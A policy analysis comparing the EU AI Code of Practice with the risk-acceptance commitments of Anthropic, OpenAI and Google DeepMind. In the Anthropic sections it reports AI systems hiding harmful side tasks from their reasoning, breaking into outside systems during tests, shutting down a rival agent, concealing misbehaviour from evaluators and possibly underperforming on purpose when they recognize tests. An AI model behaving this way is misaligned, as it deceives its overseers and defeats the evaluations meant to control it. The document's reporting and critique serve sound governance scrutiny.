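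After release, the AI Office can check whether any of the listed conditions has come true. If one has, the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification is undermined, and under Measure 7.6 it must update the report. Other grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, a material change in the model's abilities, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the old results. An update requires the provider to repeat the whole assessment, including the finding on acceptability. If the provider is changing a model already on the market, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. It also sends an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

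This is close to a safety case, but the chapter does not require an independent party to review the whole argument. The outside evaluators test the model, but they do not have to agree that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How much the provider controls

The provider writes its own criteria and controls when they change. It must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, which should prevent a company from drafting its first criteria on release day to fit the test results. But the provider may update the framework as appropriate, and the measure on updates sets no waiting period. The provider must log what changed and why, and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. A company that found its model slightly over a limit could therefore raise the limit, record its reasons and release the model. The framework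 must stay at least "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office could object that the new limit fell short of that, though probably after the release.

The AI Office doesn't approve the Model Report. The provider must make it available by the time the model goes on the market, so the AI Office may first see it on the day of release. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can delay the full report by up to 15 business days. It must still send an interim report without delay, containing its justification for judging the risk acceptable and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. Most of the test results behind that justification may therefore arrive up to three weeks later.

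How closely the AI Office can read the reports depends on its staff. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter supported expanding the office's safety unit to 100 people. They also urged the Commission to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, with higher pay and faster hiring. A justification for accepting a risk of mass casualties may run to hundreds of pages of specialist evidence, and an understaffed office can do little more than check that each required part is present.

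The public sees less than the AI Office does. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticized this limit because it reduces outside scrutiny of companies' safety practices. California doesn't require developers to find that a model's risk is acceptable, as the EU code does, but it does require a public summary with each new frontier model. The public may therefore learn more about a model's dangers under California's rules than under the code.

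### Models that pass by comparison

The chapter requires less for a "similarly safe or safer model", because many new models are smaller or cheaper versions of existing ones and repeating every test on them would waste effort. The provider picks a reference model and must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on short benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The provider must also know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

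A provider doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if its model qualifies for that risk. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update. Providers don't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a qualifying model either.

A model can serve as the reference for this comparison if it went through the full assessment and the provider found its risks acceptable. It can also serve without that finding if it was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks unacceptable. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs named at the time as examples of the most advanced models, meet the date condition. The European Commission gives providers until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025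 into line with the Act, so a company could in the meantime rely on a reference model that doesn't yet comply.

This matters less at the frontier, because a model that is clearly more capable than every reference can't use the rule. The greater worry is that a series of minor increases could add up to a large one without a full set of tests. That could happen if a model that passed by comparison, and so skipped parts of the assessment, can itself become a reference. The chapter doesn't settle whether it can. A reference can also lose its status, for instance if evidence shows that its risks were never acceptable. A provider that relied on it then has six months to find another reference or complete the skipped tests, and the chapter doesn't automatically require it to withdraw the newer model during that time.

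Commitment 6, on security against theft, uses a different comparison, exempting any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. The exemption also means that when one company publishes a powerful model, the Code's security standard drops for companies with less capable models.

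### Who signed, and what the others must show

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. TechInformed reported that xAI called the rest of the Code "overreach" and that no Chinese companies were among the first signatories. Meta declined to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reported.

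Meta still has to obey the Act. Under Article 55, a provider that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a European technical standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission then assesses. The underlying duty is still to assess and mitigate risks, so the provider could argue that its tests were thorough and its safeguards sensible without ever comparing the remaining risk with a criterion. The Commission maintains in its published answers to questions that the Code creates no new obligations and extends no existing ones, which helps this argument. If so, promising to withhold models with unacceptable risk must be only one of several ways to satisfy Article 55. The contrast with Article 9 also favours Meta, because legislators explicitly required a finding of acceptable risk there and could have done the same in Article 55.

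The word "adequate" favours the Commission, because deciding whether a filter that stops 90% of attempts is adequate requires some idea of how much risk may remain. CSET thinks the Code will be a useful signal of the depth and rigour the EU might expect from companies that haven't signed it. A non-signatory could therefore face an acceptability test in practice, but the Commission would choose the acceptable level of risk, possibly after the release. A company that wants to set its own criteria has a strong reason to sign.

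The other reasons are practical. The European Commission has promised that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025), Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity", a phrase that Article 55 uses only for European technical standards. Following the Code helps demonstrate compliance, but the Commission could still conclude that a signatory's safeguards fell short of the Act's requirements.

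Signing doesn't make the Code law either. If a signatory released a model after finding its risks unacceptable, it would break its promise and lose its easiest way to show compliance. To impose a fine, the Commission would still have to show that the company had infringed the Act. If the company had copied its European acceptance criteria into its California framework, which it must follow by law, the state's Attorney General would have a simpler case than the Commission.

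### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office promised signatories that for the first year it would treat incomplete compliance with the Code as good faith. That year ended on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models before release. It can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe €600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model.

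Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission its power over the models themselves. The Commission may request safeguards if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It therefore has to substantiate its concern that the model is dangerous, whereas the Code requires the company to justify its view that the risk is acceptable. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. The article also lets the Commission request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on matters such as documentation and copyright, but not with Article 55, which covers safety. The Commission would have to use its other powers to address a safety failing.

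The AI Office took its first formal step within the month by sending two sets of requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them August 29. One set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a report by the Swiss news agency AWP, names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. It also gives the view of Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Code, however, lets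 a provider release a very dangerous model if the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

Both companies had disclosed that their models broke into other organizations' systems during tests in 2026. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of October 14. Article 55 supports coverage because it extends to risks that stem from a model's development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. The Code is clearer for signatories, who must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. A breach by an unreleased model could also undermine the justification for a similar model already on sale,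 and the provider would then have to update that model's report.

On Friday, November 6, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests. None of the questions she described was about whether a company's acceptance criteria were strict enough.

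She did, however, describe testing by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't mention outside experts, and the detailed requirement to use them comes from the Code. Her remark to journalists isn't a legal interpretation, but if the Commission reads the Code's other measures into the Act in the same way, companies that never signed the Code could also have to judge their risks acceptable before release. Virkkunen said requests for information are always the first step and that the Commission can also open investigations.

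## Anthropic: from promising acceptable risk to publishing Risk Reports

Anthropic signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it has promised to release a model in Europe only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a similar promise until February 24, 2026, when the company replaced it with a duty to publish regular Risk Reports. In these reports, Anthropic rates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. In most situations, the new policy lets Anthropic release a model it considers dangerous, as long as it admits the danger and gives its reasons.

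### The promise in version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". It matched capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, which Anthropic had designed to make the risk at each threshold acceptable. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons had to meet the ASL-3 standards against misuse and theft. The policy gave no figure for an acceptable level of risk. Once a model met the required standard, Anthropic could treat its risk as acceptable without estimating how likely an attack still was.

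Anthropic bore the burden of proof. If it could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. To meet the ASL-3 standard against misuse, it had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous help. A filter that stops 90% of attempts would probably not meet this standard, since attackers can keep trying. But Anthropic set no pass mark for tests of its safeguards, because it thought the right mark would depend on how well it could detect and fix a breach.

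If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. If the problem was security, it would delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and pause training of any equally capable model until the security standard was in place. It expected that it would rarely need the harshest of these steps.

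Version 2.2's closest requirement to a safety case applied once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, a threshold called AI R&D-4. The company then had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels, in a document called an "affirmative case".

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, decided whether a model met these requirements. A footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the old commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier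 AI developers would do the same", which omits the footnote's exception.

### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out had become harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a Sabotage Risk Report on the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Sabotage here means harmful action by the model itself, such as tampering with the training of its successor.

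In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic put the sabotage risk at "very low but not negligible", according to an outside review by METR (2025). The evidence was harder to interpret for Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, discussed the tests in the model's system card in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In one test, the model was given a harmful side task. Earlier models had revealed the task in their written reasoning, but Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this. Another test measured how well the model could time rare harmful actions, but Anthropic had not drawn out its full ability and had little confidence in the result. Mowshowitz thought that releasing Opus 4.6 was the right decision but that the process behind it was "breaking down".

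METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to the unredacted text and recorded that Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. According to a machine-written summary by the aggregator PulseAugur, METR generally agreed that the risk of a catastrophic outcome was low, but its main disagreements were that models might behave better when they recognize a test, which would weaken the evidence, and that some misbehaviour might have escaped detection.

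Two weeks after the sabotage report, version 3.0 removed both the AI R&D-4 threshold and the affirmative case that came with it.

### What a Risk Report must contain

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since, and the version in force in early November was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models the company offers publicly and any internal model that poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Anthropic can release a model before the next Risk Report is due, but if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, the company publishes a separate analysis at release, which can form part of the system card.

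Anthropic must begin the report by explaining how it chose which threats to assess, describing each one, and presenting its test results and other evidence for every model covered. It must also describe its safeguards and how well they work.

Anthropic must next assess the "remaining absolute risk" from each threat, its term for residual risk without any reduction for what other companies' models already do. It must then give an overall assessment and explain "whether, and if so why" it believes the benefits justify the risks. The policy doesn't require a number, so Anthropic can rate a risk as "low". It also sets no level of risk at which Anthropic must conclude that the benefits are too small to justify it.

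Anthropic must also report noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report, including temporary lapses, and reconsider the decisions it has made since then to use new models internally. An ordinary system card includes no such review of whether the previous one was right.

This duty to justify release is weaker than an acceptability standard because Anthropic could meet it without finding the risk low, for example by pointing to competitors' similar models.

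### Marginal risk and who approves it

The argument about competitors relies on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Suppose ten companies offer similar models, and each carries the familiar 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Together they produce a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If one company withdraws its model, nine in ten of the attackers who would have used it switch to a rival's model and do just as well there. The withdrawal lowers the total by

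1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 per year

Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of 1 in 100,000. But those ten figures add up to only 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the risk the public faces, and no company has to take responsibility for the rest.

Version 3.4 has some protection against this. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If the company finds that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed, its report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and state the benefits of continuing. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

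Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and decide what to deploy. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, must also approve the report. The company's own leaders judge whether marginal risk played a major role.

Outside review is mandatory only when two conditions are both met: the report covers a "highly capable" model, which is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review of any report, and since April 2026 its approval has been required for the choice of reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They assess the reasoning and the redactions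 but cannot stop a release. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, so their verdict may come after the decision.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", as it did under version 2.2.

### What Anthropic still promises on its own

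Version 3.4 keeps the old standard as a recommendation to the whole industry. For each capability threshold, Anthropic writes that a developer "should make a strong argument" that the danger is under control, for example that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide whether the arguments are good enough, which is stricter than version 2.2, where its own executives decided. But it writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally". Its Risk Reports must discuss, as relevant, whether it meets them, so a report can state that it does not.

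Some of Anthropic's promises don't depend on what its competitors do. It has committed to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters and controls on who may bypass them. It has also committed to keep logs of all critical AI development work and analyze them for security threats and misbehaviour. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap contains public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for breaking its filters that worked at least as well as paying outside hackers to break them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

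In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delaying in two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It does not commit to delaying when a careless competitor is close behind, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

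None of this is necessarily enforceable in California, because Anthropic addresses its legal duties there in a separate compliance framework. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that this framework was weaker and had no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that chief executive Dario Amodei defended both the framework and the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility.

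The thresholds have also changed. Version 3.0 set one for models that could "significantly help" well-supported groups create chemical or biological weapons that are far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed it to models that can functionally replace scarce world-leading experts. The new wording is broader in one way, because it includes weapons with consequences only comparable to those of COVID-19. But a model that gives an expert team substantial help without replacing such a specialist no longer crosses the threshold.

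### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published the first Risk Report with version 3.0 in February 2026. The report covered Opus 4.6 and rated the risk from misalignment "very low". METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in May and wrote that Anthropic had concluded the risk there was also "very low".

Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026) on August 14, covering the period to July 15. The report dealt mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased model called Model 2, which the company's staff already used heavily. Anthropic drew its conclusion about misalignment from eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It claimed only that its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe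 if such misalignment did exist.

These phrases leave a wide range of possible risks. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%. The chance that hidden misalignment exists and that the safeguards would fail against it is then

0.01 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.004, or 1 in 250

If "very unlikely" means 0.01% instead, the answer is 1 in 25,000. Anyone comparing the report with a numerical limit on risk would first have to ask Anthropic which probability it meant.

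Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models, including cyberattacks that three of them carried out during tests. The Japanese trade publication ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* focuses more on Mythos 5's behaviour in deliberately extreme tests. In an experiment where several AI agents competed in a shared workspace, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. It also hid some of its bad behaviour from evaluators.

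Anthropic conceded that its tests might not reveal how models behave outside them. Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company thought its models might recognize tests more often than its researchers could detect, and might deliberately perform badly on tests of dangerous abilities. This especially weakens favourable results as evidence of safety, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

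The report also revealed a failure that the February report had missed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapon filters did not work on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The gap affected 133 million exchanges. The Russian report *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) attributes this to a setting meant for employees, which switched off both the filters and the logging. About 50,000 contractors had used the platforms. Anthropic later had another model search the conversations. It flagged 1,197 as suspicious, and staff read 62 of those closely. They found no clear malicious use, but the company concluded that other unknown problems had become more likely.

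Version 2.2 was in force for most of those eleven months, and its promise of acceptable risk did not help Anthropic find the gap. If Anthropic had concluded in February that the risk was acceptable, it would have relied on the same false belief that the filters worked. The duty to report lapses in safeguards did at least make the failure and the correction of the earlier assessment public.

Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review the report. The review described the report as mostly candid, but criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record justified and objected that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A model's opinion of a report about its own dangers is weak evidence that the report is sound, but readers can still ask Anthropic about the omission.

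Anthropic did not pause after the higher rating, and its policy did not require it to. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and finished training two more internal models by October. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 included an estimated speed-up in AI development of at least 1.5 times.

### The dispute over automated research

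The personal blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the automated-research rating as still "low", although METR had described the February finding as "very low". Whether or not the rating changed, Anthropic expressed less confidence than before, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5, twelve weeks after the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because a threshold of this kind is defined by what a model can do or how fast AI is advancing, and harm may still be unlikely after the threshold is crossed.

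The main threshold in version 3.4 can be met in two ways. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress runs at twice both the rate the company would expect without major AI contributions and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. For the second, automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. For example, if better hardware and algorithms together produced a ninefold gain each year, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9²).

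METR's separate investigation of Anthropic's research put the company close to that threshold. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, reports that scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. The interval extends well below and well above two, so the data alone don't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

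Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that it probably had. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation and was giving her own view. She also quoted Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an updated filing, Anthropic added that it has not yet designated any current model as past the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. It also admitted there that it had not always noticed acceleration promptly. The company is considering another change to the scaling policy, to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

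Under version 2.2, a comparable finding would have required, at a minimum, security strong enough to keep governments from stealing the model. Under version 3.4, such a finding would require outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, and could force a delay if Anthropic had a clear lead. The company had already invited METR in voluntarily.

Outsiders still can't check most of METR's work. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made checking harder, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would help others go faster too. He promised that an analysis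 of where Anthropic stood against its policy would follow in the coming weeks. An outsider's acceptance can still reassure the public when the evidence is secret, but people then have to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's honesty.

### The competitor argument

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the old promise was that one company cannot control the total risk. If a careful developer pauses and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer also loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models and has less influence over the industry and governments. OpenAI's framework also has a clause on competitors.

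The argument is strongest when rivals' models are nearly as good and the rivals would act the same whatever the careful company did. In the example of ten companies, a lone withdrawal removed only a tenth of the risk from the withdrawn model, on the assumption that nine in ten attackers would find an equally useful substitute. If the withdrawn model is much better than the rest, most attackers won't find one, and withholding the model removes most of its risk. The calculation also leaves out that a pause may persuade rivals or governments to act. Anthropic itself wrote in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

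Amodei wrote in his reply to Calvin that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Meanwhile, it gave them to selected partners so that they could improve their defences. He estimated that the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. So a company can delay alone and stay at the frontier, at least when it starts ahead. That loss also explains why Anthropic would hesitate to promise such delays when it has no lead.

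GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research organization on AI governance, raises the separate worry that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. Every developer can argue that its competitors are not holding back. That argument could lead all of them to drop their conditions at once, which would make it true. Anthropic's answer is to seek rules that bind every developer. In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and several rival companies supported him.

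Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Critics on discussion forums made the same complaint, and one recalled Anthropic employees telling him to hold the company to the policy. Anthropic had warned in the footnote on competitors that the safeguards might change, which weakens this objection a little. But the footnote applied only if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection, creating a serious risk, and Anthropic did not claim that this had happened.

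Even if the competitor argument succeeds, it only justifies removing the condition on release. A company could still compare its remaining risk with a fixed limit, publicly report that the risk is unacceptable, and explain that it is going ahead because a pause would make matters worse. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to acknowledge significant absolute risk, but not to say in advance how much risk would be too much.

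### Whether costly thresholds discourage candour

Another argument for the change is about incentives. Suppose a company's researchers think there is an even chance that their model has crossed a threshold, and crossing it would mean a six-month delay. The executives who must decide would suffer from the delay, and they could avoid it without lying, by asking for more tests or adopting the narrower of two plausible definitions. If crossing the threshold had only minor consequences, they would have less to lose by publishing the researchers' estimate unchanged.

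The difficulty over AI R&D-4 fits this account, because the assessment became more subjective just as the consequences came closer. GovAI also thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It values the Risk Reports' transparency but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting.

Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as above it, so uncertainty counted against release. Under version 3.4, a model counts as "highly capable" only when Anthropic concludes that it is, so uncertainty now favours the company. If a model had an even chance of having crossed the threshold, version 2.2 would have required its safeguards, but version 3.4 might not require outside review.

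Anthropic had also admitted failures under the old policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy then required between current models and the next threshold. The strict rule had not kept the company from admitting this, but the company removed the fixed buffer at the same time, saying that the science of testing could not support a precise figure.

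Experience since February is mixed. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he wrote that he had been wrong, because the August report revealed much that Anthropic had no obligation to disclose. His concession assumed that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Lower stakes have not produced a clear answer on the automated-research threshold. In July, Anthropic revised the definition to exclude cases where AI tools speed up research but overall progress is steady or slowing, explaining that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Its plainest public statement on how close it is to the threshold came in a document for investors, who can sue a company for misleading them.

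## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: company decisions that safeguards are sufficient

OpenAI and Google DeepMind still promise in their policies to release a highly capable model only after finding that safeguards have made the remaining risk small enough. Anthropic dropped a similar promise in February 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each make this finding themselves, and neither policy gives a number for how much risk is acceptable. Both policies focus on release, although several incidents in 2026 happened while models were still in training, testing or internal use.

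### High, Critical and the two reports

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so an attack that killed 500 people could meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

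OpenAI defines two capability thresholds for each kind of ability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level creates a danger with no real precedent. In biology, this could mean helping an expert develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is that, for several months, a generation of progress in AI models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

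OpenAI's staff first compile their test results in a Capabilities Report. The tests should show the most that an attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI runs them on a version that almost never refuses. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the report and determines whether the model has reached a threshold. OpenAI decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached one, but the group can also weigh other evidence.

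If the model has reached a threshold, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned release, the safeguards against each, and evidence of how well they work. It should also assess the residual risk. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards meet this standard, and a Critical model must meet the same standard during development.

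This is an acceptability standard, but a vague one. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, objects that sufficiently minimizing the risk sounds like the right requirement at any level of danger. OpenAI does set how effective each safeguard must be. For example, it might require the invented model's filter to stop 90% of attempts. That would reduce a yearly attack risk of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but a risk of 1 in 10 only to 1 in 100. The filter would meet the requirement in both cases, and the framework sets no limit on the risk that remains.

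### Who accepts the risk at OpenAI

OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, and the group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release the model and accepts any residual risk. The decision-maker can reject the group's advice or decide without waiting for it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI doesn't need any outsider's agreement, though it brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available.

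*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind these assessments, in July 2026. OpenAI denied this in August and said the team remained. The framework sets no minimum size or level of independence for the staff who prepare the reports, so it would not have prevented such a change.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the competitor's. Even when OpenAI doesn't invoke this clause, the advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards suffice, so a competitor's weak safeguards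 can count in favour of a release without OpenAI announcing that they did.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked ability and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI also publishes information about the safeguards. It may summarize or redact all of this, and it doesn't promise to publish either of the two internal reports.

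OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It applies to released models and in some cases to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May, it explained that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond current law. As with Anthropic's two documents, California's Attorney General may be unable to enforce a promise that OpenAI makes only in the Preparedness Framework.

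### Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer to the wording of the EU's Code. Under version 3.1, published on April 17, 2026, the company releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds only after "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". If the model has reached a critical capability level, where it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, the assessment must include a safety case. The previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced explicit decisions on acceptability. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe, at which the company must still determine that the residual risk is acceptable but doesn't need a safety case.

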